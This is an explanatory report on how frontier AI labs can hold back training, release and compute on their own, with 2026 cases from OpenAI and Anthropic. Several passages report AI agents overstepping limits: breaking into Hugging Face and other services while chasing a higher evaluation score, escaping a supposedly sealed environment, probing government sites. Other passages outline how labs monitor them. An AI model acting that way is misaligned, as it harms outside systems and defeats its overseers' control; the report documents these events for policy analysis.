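# What a Frontier AI Lab Can Hold Back on Its Own

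## What unilateral restraint means and where a lab can apply it

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are leading examples. A lab practices unilateral restraint when it chooses to train, use, sell or publish less than its staff and equipment allow, without a legal order or a matching promise from rivals.

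In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with threats to human survival, asked every lab to pause its training runs for six months. The antitrust researcher Felstead (2026) notes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that none did. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each held back some of their own training. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that extra time would have helped little in 2023, because the models were too weak for anyone to learn much about AI's risks by studying them. He now thinks that an extra year or two spent on making current models behave as intended could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong.

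### The life of a frontier model

A model begins in capabilities research, where staff look for designs and training methods that will make the next model more capable. A lab can give this research fewer people or less compute, the computing power used to train, test and run models. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from capability teams to work such as alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as intended and respond to human oversight.

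A lab can next hold back at pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which the model learns from a huge body of data. The lab can start pretraining later or run it on a smaller scale, and a late start delays everything that depends on the new model.

In reinforcement learning, developers give the model tasks and reward it for completing them well. The tasks may involve running code and using tools, so a model can do damage during training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists these training runs among the company's riskiest work, because they can combine advanced capabilities with access to sensitive systems and networks. A lab can pause a run, make it smaller, or choose not to start it.

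Labs test models during and after training. The results often give a lab its reason to hold back, but the tests also carry risks. During an internal test in July 2026, several OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI then stopped all research-cluster runs in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, and let them resume case by case.

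Internal deployment, the use of a model by the lab's own staff and systems, often starts before any public release. Part of that use is research on the next model, so this stage feeds back into the first. A lab can break this loop by setting a fixed waiting period after training, during which it does not use the new model to build more capable ones.

Before releasing a model to outside users, a lab can wait or choose staged access, giving the model first to selected users and only later, if at all, to everyone. It can also leave out or block a dangerous capability, or refuse certain customers. Finally, a lab can withhold research findings or the model's weights, the learned parameters that let anyone run and modify it. A lab cannot take back weights that others have already copied, so the choice to withhold them matters most before the first download.

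These stages overlap because a lab usually has several models in progress at once, so judging an act of restraint requires looking at what else the lab kept doing. As Rojas notes, Anthropic kept selling its current products while it delayed its next pretraining run. Similarly, a lab that postpones a release may keep using the model internally at full speed.

### Where the boundary runs

A decision counts as unilateral restraint if the lab could have done more, no authority ordered it to do less, and no rival promised the same in return. The restraint is best measured against what the lab had the means to do and would otherwise have done.

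A coordinated slowdown does not meet the last condition. Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing* describes one in which a developer pauses certain work when its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers hear of it and pause related work too, and all of them resume only once they meet safety thresholds.

A law may require exactly what a cautious lab would choose for itself. *How to pace the US frontier*, from the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggests that the government might let companies do AI research only with models trained at least nine months earlier. A lab that adopted this rule on its own would be practicing unilateral restraint. If the law required it, the lab would be complying and could not drop the rule when a rival pulled ahead.

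A delay that a government requires is not unilateral restraint, because the company is not free to carry on. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks in mid-2026 to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 after officials judged that it had similar capabilities.

Safeguards are harder to classify as restraint, because many of them use resources without holding anything back. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring of models at work adds roughly 20% to the compute it monitors, but the work goes on. A safeguard becomes restraint when the lab stops work until it is ready. Anthropic's embedded evaluators are independent assessors who work inside the lab with roughly the access of an employee. Amodei rightly calls the commitment to admit them unilateral, but their presence does not by itself slow or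 limit anything. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the voluntary accord six AI firms signed with President Trump in September 2026 concerns internal controls, audits and board oversight. A firm could do all of that without slowing down. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, even lists "press ahead" as one of the accord's terms.

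Blocking a capability or refusing a customer counts as unilateral restraint because the lab withholds something it could have supplied. Such steps may not delay the next model, however, so some unilateral restraint does no pacing. Pacing means slowing the growth of capabilities, without stopping development, so that safety work can keep up. Governments can also pace an industry by law.

Restraint also varies in how long it lasts and what it depends on. Anthropic's pretraining delay is temporary. It lasts at least six weeks, and longer if the company is not satisfied with its safety progress by January. A rule that requires a waiting period for every new model is standing restraint, because it applies again each time. Either kind can be unconditional or apply only while some condition is met, such as the lab being ahead of its rivals.

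### Hard cases

Delaying a release is not always restraint. Suppose a lab finishes a model that it could release, finds that it scores below a competitor's, and spends two more months improving it. This is not restraint, because a company that cared only about sales would have done the same, and the lab's staff spent those months making the model more capable. A launch that slips because a data center is not ready is not restraint either, since the lab could not have gone faster.

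A pause after an incident is harder to classify as unilateral restraint. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Hugging Face breach had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). No official had ordered the pause, but the first emergency stop is better described as damage control, because almost any firm would switch off a system that was attacking outsiders. In August, however, OpenAI was still choosing to hold back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. Anthropic's pretraining delay is a clearer example of restraint, because Amodei says no incident or suspected incident prompted it.

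Some promises lapse if rivals go ahead. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge* reports that Anthropic's revised safety framework, its published policy on which risks call for which safeguards, commits it to delay development only if its leaders believe both that it leads the race and that the risk of catastrophe is serious. Such a delay would be conditional but still unilateral, since Anthropic judges the conditions itself and no rival has to do anything in return. In June 2026 the company said it expected to slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so too, which is instead an offer to coordinate. Neither statement restrains development until Anthropic acts on it.

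The last hard case is a delay that also benefits the company. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced its delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), though a one-day move has many possible causes. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that when OpenAI was weighing a slowdown in September, it was so short of compute that it had stopped taking new subscribers to its $200 plan. A reader commenting on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the compute on later stages anyway.

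A delay that benefits the company can still count as restraint if the lab would not have delayed without the safety reason, though outsiders can seldom tell. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has no real choice, for reasons that are not obvious. Extending the delay in January, when the compute might be more useful elsewhere, would be stronger evidence of restraint.

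### Why a lab might act alone

The argument against slowing down first is that labs face a prisoner's dilemma. They might all be better off if they all slowed down, but each gains by keeping its pace, whatever the others do. More than a thousand employees of frontier companies acknowledged that pressure in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a petition for government help. Anthropic conceded in June that a lone pause "would change who the front-runner is" and do little else. The same month, OpenAI argued in a report quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that democratic governments should set the rules, not "private companies acting alone".

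Some hazards, though, arise inside the lab. If a model might break out of its test environment during training, the company training it can prevent the harm whether or not anyone else slows down.

A lab may also hope that competitors will copy its restraint. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "race to the top" and gives hiring as an example. When a recruit picks Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such conversations, he says, those companies take much more interest in the practice. He adds that customers and the press sometimes have the same effect. Amodei is an interested party, and he is describing practices that help with recruiting, whereas giving up months of a lead is a lot to ask of a competitor.

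Public trust is another motive. Altman said OpenAI's turn toward safety would have a downside, but one worth accepting to maintain confidence that American companies develop AI responsibly, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). Amodei also presents Anthropic's voluntary steps as a demonstration of the principles he wants Congress to enact.

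### The antitrust limit on acting together

Antitrust law is another reason for labs to act separately. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a central American antitrust statute, bans agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. But courts treat a narrow group, such as agreements to limit output, as illegal "per se", without examining the justification. A joint pause is, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products. Felstead sees little risk under Section 1 in a pause by one lab, because it involves no agreement.

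The antitrust risk grows with the degree of commitment. Felstead considers several versions of Alaga and Schuett's scheme. He has little concern about labs that each decide for themselves under public pressure. A formal pact to pause risks per se treatment. An arrangement in which each lab contracts separately with a shared auditor is easier to defend, although one lab's failed test would still hold back another lab's product. The commitments, notices, checks and penalties for defectors that might make a joint pause hold are also evidence of an agreement. Safety may not work as a defense. The Supreme Court rejected it when an association of engineers argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public.

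On September 18, 2026, subscribers to four AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). They allege that the companies reached an agreement to slow down, largely on September 12, when Amodei published his first essay on pacing and leaders of the other three replied in support. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own, but a lab that announces its restraint and urges others to follow may be sued for urging them.

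Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations, while Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for one to begin. AI companies also approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption, but the Trump administration dismissed the idea (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a statute requiring labs to stop at set capability thresholds, because labs would then be obeying the law rather than conspiring, but in June he saw no sign of such a statute.

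### Four tests

Whether restraint does any good depends first on how competitors respond. They may slow down too, carry on as before, or speed up to gain an advantage. The race-to-the-top model predicts that rivals will follow a lab's restraint, while the prisoner's dilemma predicts that they won't.

A second test is whether the lab loses staff. Researchers who joined to build the most capable models may leave a lab that holds back and take their knowledge to one that does not. Others may join because of the restraint, as Amodei says some of Anthropic's recruits did.

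Counterfactual delay is how much later a capability arrives anywhere in the world because one lab held back. It can be far shorter than the pause. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) uses the AI Futures Project's modeling to estimate that Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The effect is this small because the company's other research continues. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

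The fourth test is whether outsiders can verify that a lab is doing what it announced. Anyone can see that a model is not on sale, but few outsiders can see whether a training run has begun or which model the researchers are using. Amodei regards embedded evaluators as the key to checking such things. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to his comparison of these evaluators with bank supervisors, who get results only because the government can impose serious penalties.

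## Releasing models later or less often

Delaying a model's release mainly limits what people outside the lab can do with it, since staff can keep using and improving it.

### Holding, spacing and gating releases

The simplest option is to finish a model and then hold it back. Outsiders cannot misuse an unreleased model unless they steal it, and competitors have no new product to match. *Was releasing Claude 3 net negative*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the usual worry that each better model one company releases encourages the others to pursue more capable models at the expense of safety. The lab loses the revenue the model would have earned in the meantime, and it may lose customers for good if a competitor sells something similar first.

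A lab could instead set a minimum interval between releases. Competitors would have fewer launches to respond to, and the lab would have time to learn how people misuse one model before selling the next. It would probably lose less revenue than under an open-ended hold. But a minimum interval does not slow training. If a lab finishes a model every two months and releases one every six, its staff will be using a model two generations ahead of the public's just before each release, and the public will then jump three generations at once. The interval also applies to every model regardless of risk, so a harmless model waits as long as a dangerous one, and the dangerous one still goes on sale when the interval ends.

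A gate makes a model's release depend on its safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) describes one. OpenAI rated each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical after taking safeguards into account. It could deploy a model only if the rating was medium or below, but it could keep developing one rated high.

Gating a release on safeguards addresses misuse more directly than delaying releases or spacing them out, and it costs little revenue if the safeguards are ready on time. It only postpones the pressure that a release puts on competitors. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* traces the practice to OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019, a precedent it describes "not as withholding, but as securing before release".

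A gate's weakness is that the lab usually runs the tests and can rewrite the rules. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critique of the company's 2026 safety framework, Anthropic has basically given up on hard barriers to release and now relies on its own judgment that the benefits exceed the risks. An Anthropic insider, writing personally in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replies that the old barriers were never as firm as they looked, because the company could always revise them and had warned that it might if other developers did not make similar commitments.

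### The first Claude

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and launched it in March 2023. Its *Core Views on AI Safety* explains that the company chose to use the model for safety research first, and began deploying it once the gap between Claude and the best public models had shrunk.

Amodei gave another reason on a podcast in February 2026, saying Anthropic had feared that a release would start an arms race and push competitors to ship powerful models without adequate safeguards, according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026). The two explanations are compatible. Anthropic also wrote in *Core Views* that it did not want to speed up progress in capabilities and tried to be careful about demonstrating them. But Amodei knew by 2026 how the race had turned out, so the earlier account is better evidence of what the company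 was thinking.

While Anthropic waited, OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and it was launching GPT-4 by the time Claude came out. Amodei called the decision to wait "very commercially expensive", and NDTV reports that Anthropic lost a market lead because of it. Nobody knows how large that lead would have been, because a small company's chatbot might not have caught on as ChatGPT did. The loss did not ruin Anthropic, whose shares began trading on the Nasdaq in November 2026.

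If releasing Claude in mid-2022 would have set off the race, holding it back delayed the race by roughly half a year at most, until ChatGPT came out. Anthropic still benefited from studying the model during that time, but it could not prevent the race, because another company could start it.

### GPT-4 and the launch of ChatGPT

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and launched it in March 2023. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the company spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before the launch. It worked with more than 50 outside experts, some of whom tried to make the model misbehave, and it trained the model to refuse certain requests, such as those for advice on committing crimes. OpenAI judged the launch version much safer than an early version, but described its safeguards as limited and sometimes brittle.

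Delaying a release is less useful if the lab changes the model after the last tests. For example, the Alignment Research Center, an outside evaluator, tested whether earlier versions of GPT-4 could copy themselves and gather resources without human help, and found them ineffective at this. The version OpenAI launched had improvements, such as the ability to handle longer texts, that were relevant to some of the weaknesses that had limited the earlier versions.

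Nor were all of those months restraint, since OpenAI also used them to make GPT-4 more helpful.

OpenAI also waited because it worried about "acceleration risk", the danger that a launch would intensify racing between companies, lower safety standards and bring advanced AI sooner. It recruited forecasters with strong track records to predict how the timing and publicity of the launch would affect this risk. They predicted that waiting another six months and launching more quietly would each reduce it. OpenAI did not wait the extra six months. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes this forecasting as still experimental.

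By then OpenAI had already set off a race by releasing a weaker model. In mid-November 2022, an executive told staff to release a free chatbot based on GPT-3.5 within two weeks, Roose (2023) reported in The New York Times. GPT-4 was nearly ready, and OpenAI planned to release it in early 2023. According to Willison's summary of Roose's article, *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, the company released ChatGPT mainly to avoid being upstaged. Two months later the chatbot had more than 30 million users.

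Delaying GPT-4 probably did OpenAI little harm, since ChatGPT was gaining users in the meantime. The delay also did little to relieve competitors, because ChatGPT put them under the pressure that OpenAI had hoped to limit. A lab can still start a race by releasing its second-best model while it holds back its best one.

Google was the most prominent competitor to react to ChatGPT. It and other large technology companies had been developing similar systems, but fears of rogue chatbots and of economic and legal trouble had slowed them down. Those fears mattered much less once ChatGPT was out. *Cage match in Valley 2* (2023) quotes a New York Times article on this change by Weise, Metz and colleagues, which was based on interviews with more than 80 executives and researchers. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023, a month before GPT-4's launch.

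In 2022, several companies were holding back models for different reasons, but their caution ended once OpenAI released one. OpenAI did so partly because it feared products that its competitors had not yet released. A company that holds back a model can still put pressure on its competitors if they suspect the model exists.

ChatGPT's launch is a single, unusual case. It showed companies that a huge number of people wanted a chatbot, which few had known. A lab that delays a release today is usually holding back an improvement to something people already use. Its competitors already know the market exists, so launching or delaying the release should change their behavior less than ChatGPT did.

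### Anthropic's 2026 pause on general release

On November 30, 2026, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" and pushed back some launches. The pause is to last until the company improves its misuse classifiers, which are automated filters that detect and block dangerous uses. Anthropic had found that the classifiers "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

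This pause is separate from the six-week delay to pretraining that Amodei announced in the same essay. The pause has no fixed length and applies to new models that would otherwise be going on general sale, while the delay holds up a model that Anthropic has yet to build. The press confused the two. Johnson's article describes the six weeks as a delay to a release, and so does the headline of Nolan (2026), *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

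Anthropic had gated a release in this way earlier in the year. At first it considered its Mythos class of models, beginning with Claude Mythos Preview, too dangerous for general release because they were so good at finding software vulnerabilities. On June 9 it put a model of that class, Claude Fable 5, on general sale, saying it was now confident in its new guardrails, as Goldman (2026) reported in Fortune. These included classifiers that block responses in high-risk areas such as cybersecurity. According to Quartz (2026), the American government, the UK AI Security Institute and other testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the new models' safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats all of them.

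Less than six months later, Anthropic decided that its classifiers were not good enough for its next models. Safeguards that are adequate for one model may fail for a stronger one, so a lab that won't release models without adequate safeguards has to improve them as fast as its models or accept repeated delays. In the dispute over hard barriers, the pause counts against the fear that a lab without firm rules will always release its models, since Anthropic held back at its own discretion. But Anthropic also decides at its own discretion when the classifiers are good enough.

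The cost of the pause is not yet clear. Amodei wrote only that it began "recently", which is too vague to compare with the dates of competitors' launches, and it was still in force at the end of November. He called such delays costly, and wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. He also wrote that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). If so, a pause of a few months could be long enough for a competitor to overtake Anthropic and offer the best public model.

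Several things limit what Anthropic loses by releasing models later or less often. It can keep selling its existing models, and it can still supply selected customers during a pause on general release. Its main competitor, OpenAI, has been cautious too. In August, it slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities. By September, both companies had slowed some releases or started them with selected partners, "but neither is stopping", according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

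### The gap between internal and public models

A common objection to late releases is that they widen the gap between what labs have and what the public knows about. When ChatGPT astonished people in late 2022, OpenAI was already testing a newer model internally. Businesses, officials and security teams prepare for the models they can see. Outside researchers cannot look for flaws in a model they cannot use, and the lab learns less about it too. OpenAI listed learning from deployment among the aims of its approach to releasing GPT-4, alongside reducing risk and enabling good uses.

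The gap matters more when the unreleased model helps to build its successors. In August 2026 Anthropic revealed an internal model, which it called Model 2, that it had no plans to release. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), staff were using Model 2 and Mythos 5 "heavily" for coding, generating data and agentic work, in which a model carries out tasks on its own. The company described a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks, though a smaller jump than Mythos had brought.

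Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it does not intend to release, and that Model 2 was one of them, so Model 2 is not an example of restraint. The lab made full use of the model while customers had no access to it. Counting unreleased models as a measure of caution would have credited Anthropic for ordinary research.

The usual reply to the objection is that a lab can disclose a model without releasing it. The public learned of Model 2, for example, because Anthropic described it in a risk report. In the same report, citing recent cybersecurity incidents, the company raised from "very low" to "low" its estimate of the risk that its models would act against their developers' intentions in high-stakes situations. It also reported signs that its models were speeding up automated research.

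Disclosure can only partly make up for outsiders' lack of access to a model, however. Anthropic wrote that it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests no longer detected improvements in what its models could do. When a company sells a model, thousands of outsiders can find what its tests missed. Readers of a risk report mostly have to trust the company, unless independent evaluators have had access to the model.

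Disclosure may also bring back some of the pressure that a late release was meant to relieve. A competitor that reads about a stronger model may hurry to match it, much as OpenAI hurried in 2022 to avoid being upstaged. The pressure is probably weaker than after a launch, because customers cannot switch to a model that is not for sale. A lab can reduce it further by reporting dangers, incidents and internal uses in detail while leaving out impressive demonstrations.

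A lab can also narrow the gap by limiting its own use of a new model. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. Unlike delaying only the public release, this slows the lab's own research.

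## Training later, with less compute or with fewer people

To slow its own progress, and not only its sales, a lab has to do less of the work that produces new models. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, Larsen and Dean (2026) identify two ways to do this. A lab can cut an input, such as training compute, experiment compute, or human or AI labor, or it can adopt a safeguard that makes it use its inputs less efficiently.

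A lab can cut inputs by postponing pretraining, pausing reinforcement learning, capping the size of a training run, or capping the share of compute or staff that goes to capabilities research. The effects differ because the lab can partly offset each measure with the inputs that measure doesn't restrict.

### What each measure holds up

Postponing a pretraining run delays the model that the lab's later work will build on, but it does not stop researchers from running experiments to find better designs, data and training methods. Most of these experiments are far smaller than the pretraining run, so they continue during the delay. They may even speed up if the lab lets researchers use the chips reserved for the run until it starts.

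A delayed training run starts with better methods. Suppose the run would have taken 90 days, and during a six-week delay the researchers find a method that gets the same result with 10% less compute. The run now takes 81 days, so the lab recovers nine of the 42 days it lost. It can also use the six weeks to improve its existing models with reinforcement learning.

A pause in reinforcement learning affects the models closest to release and immediately stops them from doing damage while they train. A short pause does little to slow progress, because the lab still has the pretrained model, its staff can prepare better tasks in the meantime, and training can usually continue from where it stopped.

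Capping the size of a training run prevents the largest single jumps in capability and lets a lab learn from smaller models first. But the lab can do many runs just under the cap. As its methods improve, a run of the same size produces a stronger model, so the cap limits capability less over time unless the lab keeps lowering it.

A lab that caps the share of compute going to capabilities research has to run fewer experiments as well as smaller training runs. Moving staff away from this research has a similar effect, since somebody has to choose the experiments and interpret the results. However, AI agents now do part of that work, so a lab that moves 100 engineers may slow its research only a little if it gives the remaining engineers more agents. A compute cap also limits the agents, because they run on the same chips.

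### OpenAI slows down in the summer

The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that they also hacked four other services.

After its emergency stop on risky research runs, OpenAI fairly quickly restored a limited, more secure way of running code. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to deploy, and used the time to strengthen its research environments, have testers attack them, and extend its monitoring.

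On August 7, OpenAI gave another reason for caution, saying that its upcoming model Astra might have critical hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI's safety framework required the company to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI paused internal activities that didn't meet its stricter security requirements, without waiting for proof that Astra had reached the critical level.

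By August 18, the two-week pause was over, but OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run and a significant number of workloads involving Astra or cybersecurity. Smaller-scale training and testing continued. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) says the company had "paused frontier training efforts", which is too broad, because OpenAI had paused one stage of training for some models and temporarily capped the size of its runs.

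Each paused workload could restart once it met the new security standard. OpenAI required stronger isolation for code that models write, and it arranged its networks so that a single breach would not open a path to the internet. It also required monitoring for reinforcement learning and for evaluations with tools. The monitoring starts with detectors that inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators.

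OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of finding something concerning. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity.

OpenAI moved safety and alignment work into the new environments first, so the restrictions should have held back capabilities research for longer. Its condition for starting the largest run was vaguer, because OpenAI did not say how much evidence from smaller runs would be enough.

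The company wrote that the security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figures. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) adds that OpenAI presented the measures as part of a broader tightening of standards, not just a reaction to the breach. OpenAI had still launched Astra by September 11, at most five weeks after announcing the slowdown. According to Siddiqui, heavy use of Astra contributed to the company's compute shortage that month.

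### Anthropic's temporary changes

Anthropic at first said it didn't need a similar pause because its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehavior that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By September 2, about two weeks later, it had slowed some of its own work.

Anthropic reviewed its cybersecurity tests over the summer. After checking more than 141,000 runs, it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had reached real outside systems through misconfigured test networks. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), an article in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报, reports that Anthropic responded by moving about 150 product engineers to security and reliability teams. The company also froze the configuration of some of its reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which models practice tasks, and paused training it considered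 non-essential.

These steps probably slowed capabilities research less than one would expect from the numbers. Product engineers mostly build features for customers, so moving them would delay products more than it would delay new models. Freezing an environment's configuration stops staff from changing it, but training in that environment can continue. Anthropic also decided for itself which training was essential.

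Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that the changes were a good first step. But he wanted predictable pacing that outsiders could verify, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". He also wanted companies to use the extra time to introduce serious preventive controls, which he thought were still missing.

### OpenAI's second halt

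OpenAI had further trouble with its controls on September 20, when one of its agents, working on an information-retrieval task in a supposedly sealed environment, found a gap in the network restrictions and reached an outside chatbot service. 北京商报 reports that the monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes and that human reviewers received it three minutes later. OpenAI considered the incident less serious than earlier ones. But Kahn (2026) notes in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the security upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack had been insufficient.

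On September 25, OpenAI announced that it had stopped training its latest models, evaluating them, and running them internally with tools. ChatGPT and its developer services stayed available. A few hours earlier, the company had disclosed a review of several summer incidents in which its agents exceeded their instructions while searching federal government websites, according to Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*.

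OpenAI also abandoned the training run in which the September escape happened. The agent had escaped even though the run already penalized escape attempts, so the company decided to begin a new run with more alignment measures. Abandoning a run costs more than pausing it, because the lab gives up the training it has already paid for.

The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to pause again as AI developed. It restarted reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on October 1, after barring internet access during frontier training. The halt therefore lasted six days from the announcement and at most 11 days from the incident, if that occurred on September 20. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* dates the incident to September 2, but September 20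 fits Kahn's report, which puts it on the weekend before September 26.

This halt affected more of OpenAI's research than the August measures did. Researchers could not use the newest models as agents, so experiments that depended on those agents also had to wait. But the halt lasted only 11 days, and the condition for restarting depended on OpenAI's own confidence. On October 22, three weeks after training resumed, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system.

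### Anthropic postpones pretraining

Anthropic next postponed a training run before it began. Pretraining had been due to start in November, so the delay was already under way when Amodei announced it on November 30. He said the two main reasons were to improve the security of the model's weights and to improve the model's alignment. AiSeek's *Anthropic pushes next model’s pre-training from November to January* (2026) adds that the company wanted to replace some components it gets from outside suppliers.

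Improving security before pretraining makes sense because nobody can steal weights that do not exist yet. Once a lab has trained a stronger model, it has something more valuable to protect, even if it never releases the model.

Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees to safety work from teams that were making models more capable, so this transfer should slow capabilities research more directly than the September transfer of product engineers. The size of the slowdown depends on how large those teams are, how long the employees stay away, and how much of their work AI agents can take over.

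StanislavKrym quotes Amodei as calling a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are so close. Anthropic will resume pretraining when it meets "a higher standard of alignment and security" than it had when it made the decision. As with OpenAI's pauses, the company itself judges whether it has met the condition.

### Why six weeks may delay danger by only days

Lifland estimates that the six-week postponement delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or one day for every 14 to 21 days that Anthropic waits. The main assumption is that Anthropic's other research continues, so the January run benefits from what researchers learn in the meantime. Better reinforcement learning on an existing model could also produce dangerous capabilities without that run.

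The estimate of two to three days is the middle of a range of outcomes from a forecasting model that nobody can yet check against events. It covers only the postponed run, and Lifland thinks it is slightly low. Anthropic's measures together would achieve somewhat more if the transfer of more than 100 employees slows the experiments that the model assumes will continue. Even so, Lifland thinks the postponement matters less than Anthropic's 14-day waiting period for using new models in capabilities research would if the company kept to it throughout the period of rapid AI progress.

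Amodei and Lifland can both be right, because Amodei is measuring how far the delay sets Anthropic back and Lifland is measuring how much later dangerous capabilities arrive. A company can lose six weeks in a close commercial race without delaying those capabilities by even one week. The slowdown from postponing one run is therefore too small to justify the commercial setback, but the delay may still be worthwhile as a safety measure if Anthropic uses the six weeks to secure the weights and improve alignment before a more powerful model exists.

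The result would be different if the lab also stopped the experiments. It could leave the chips reserved for the postponed run idle, or give them to customers and safety researchers, so that the delay did not free up compute for other capabilities work. Larsen and Dean propose a lasting version of this.

### Capping research's share of compute

Larsen and Dean want AI companies to move compute from capabilities research to other uses. They illustrate this with a hypothetical company whose figures do not add up to exactly 100%.

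| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Filters against misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research and development, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Capabilities research's share of compute falls by 45 percentage points, which leaves it with about 29% of the compute it had before. Most of the difference goes to customers, whose share grows about 2.7-fold. Compute for safety and other non-capabilities research nearly triples from a very small base, but is still less than capabilities research gets.

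The large share of compute for customers makes the proposal less expensive for a company than it may look. A lab with more demand than chips, as OpenAI had in September, could earn money by using the compute it took from research to serve customers. The main cost would come later, when competitors that had kept up their research offered better models. A cap is also easier to adopt when customers are waiting, since a lab without enough demand would have to leave chips idle or find more safety research to do.

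For a cap to work, a lab has to define capabilities research. Larsen and Dean include anything that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. That covers experimenting on algorithms and data, producing and filtering training data, training models, and using AI agents internally for any of these. Serving a customer does not count, unless the company then trains on the resulting data.

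The broad definition prevents a lab from relabeling capabilities work as safety work just because it has some safety benefit. But it could also penalize useful safety research. For example, an experiment that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may make it both safer and more capable, and would then have to compete with ordinary capabilities work for the same small share of compute. Larsen and Dean acknowledge many borderline cases, but think the exact line matters little as long as a lab cannot use compute outside the cap to make its models much more capable.

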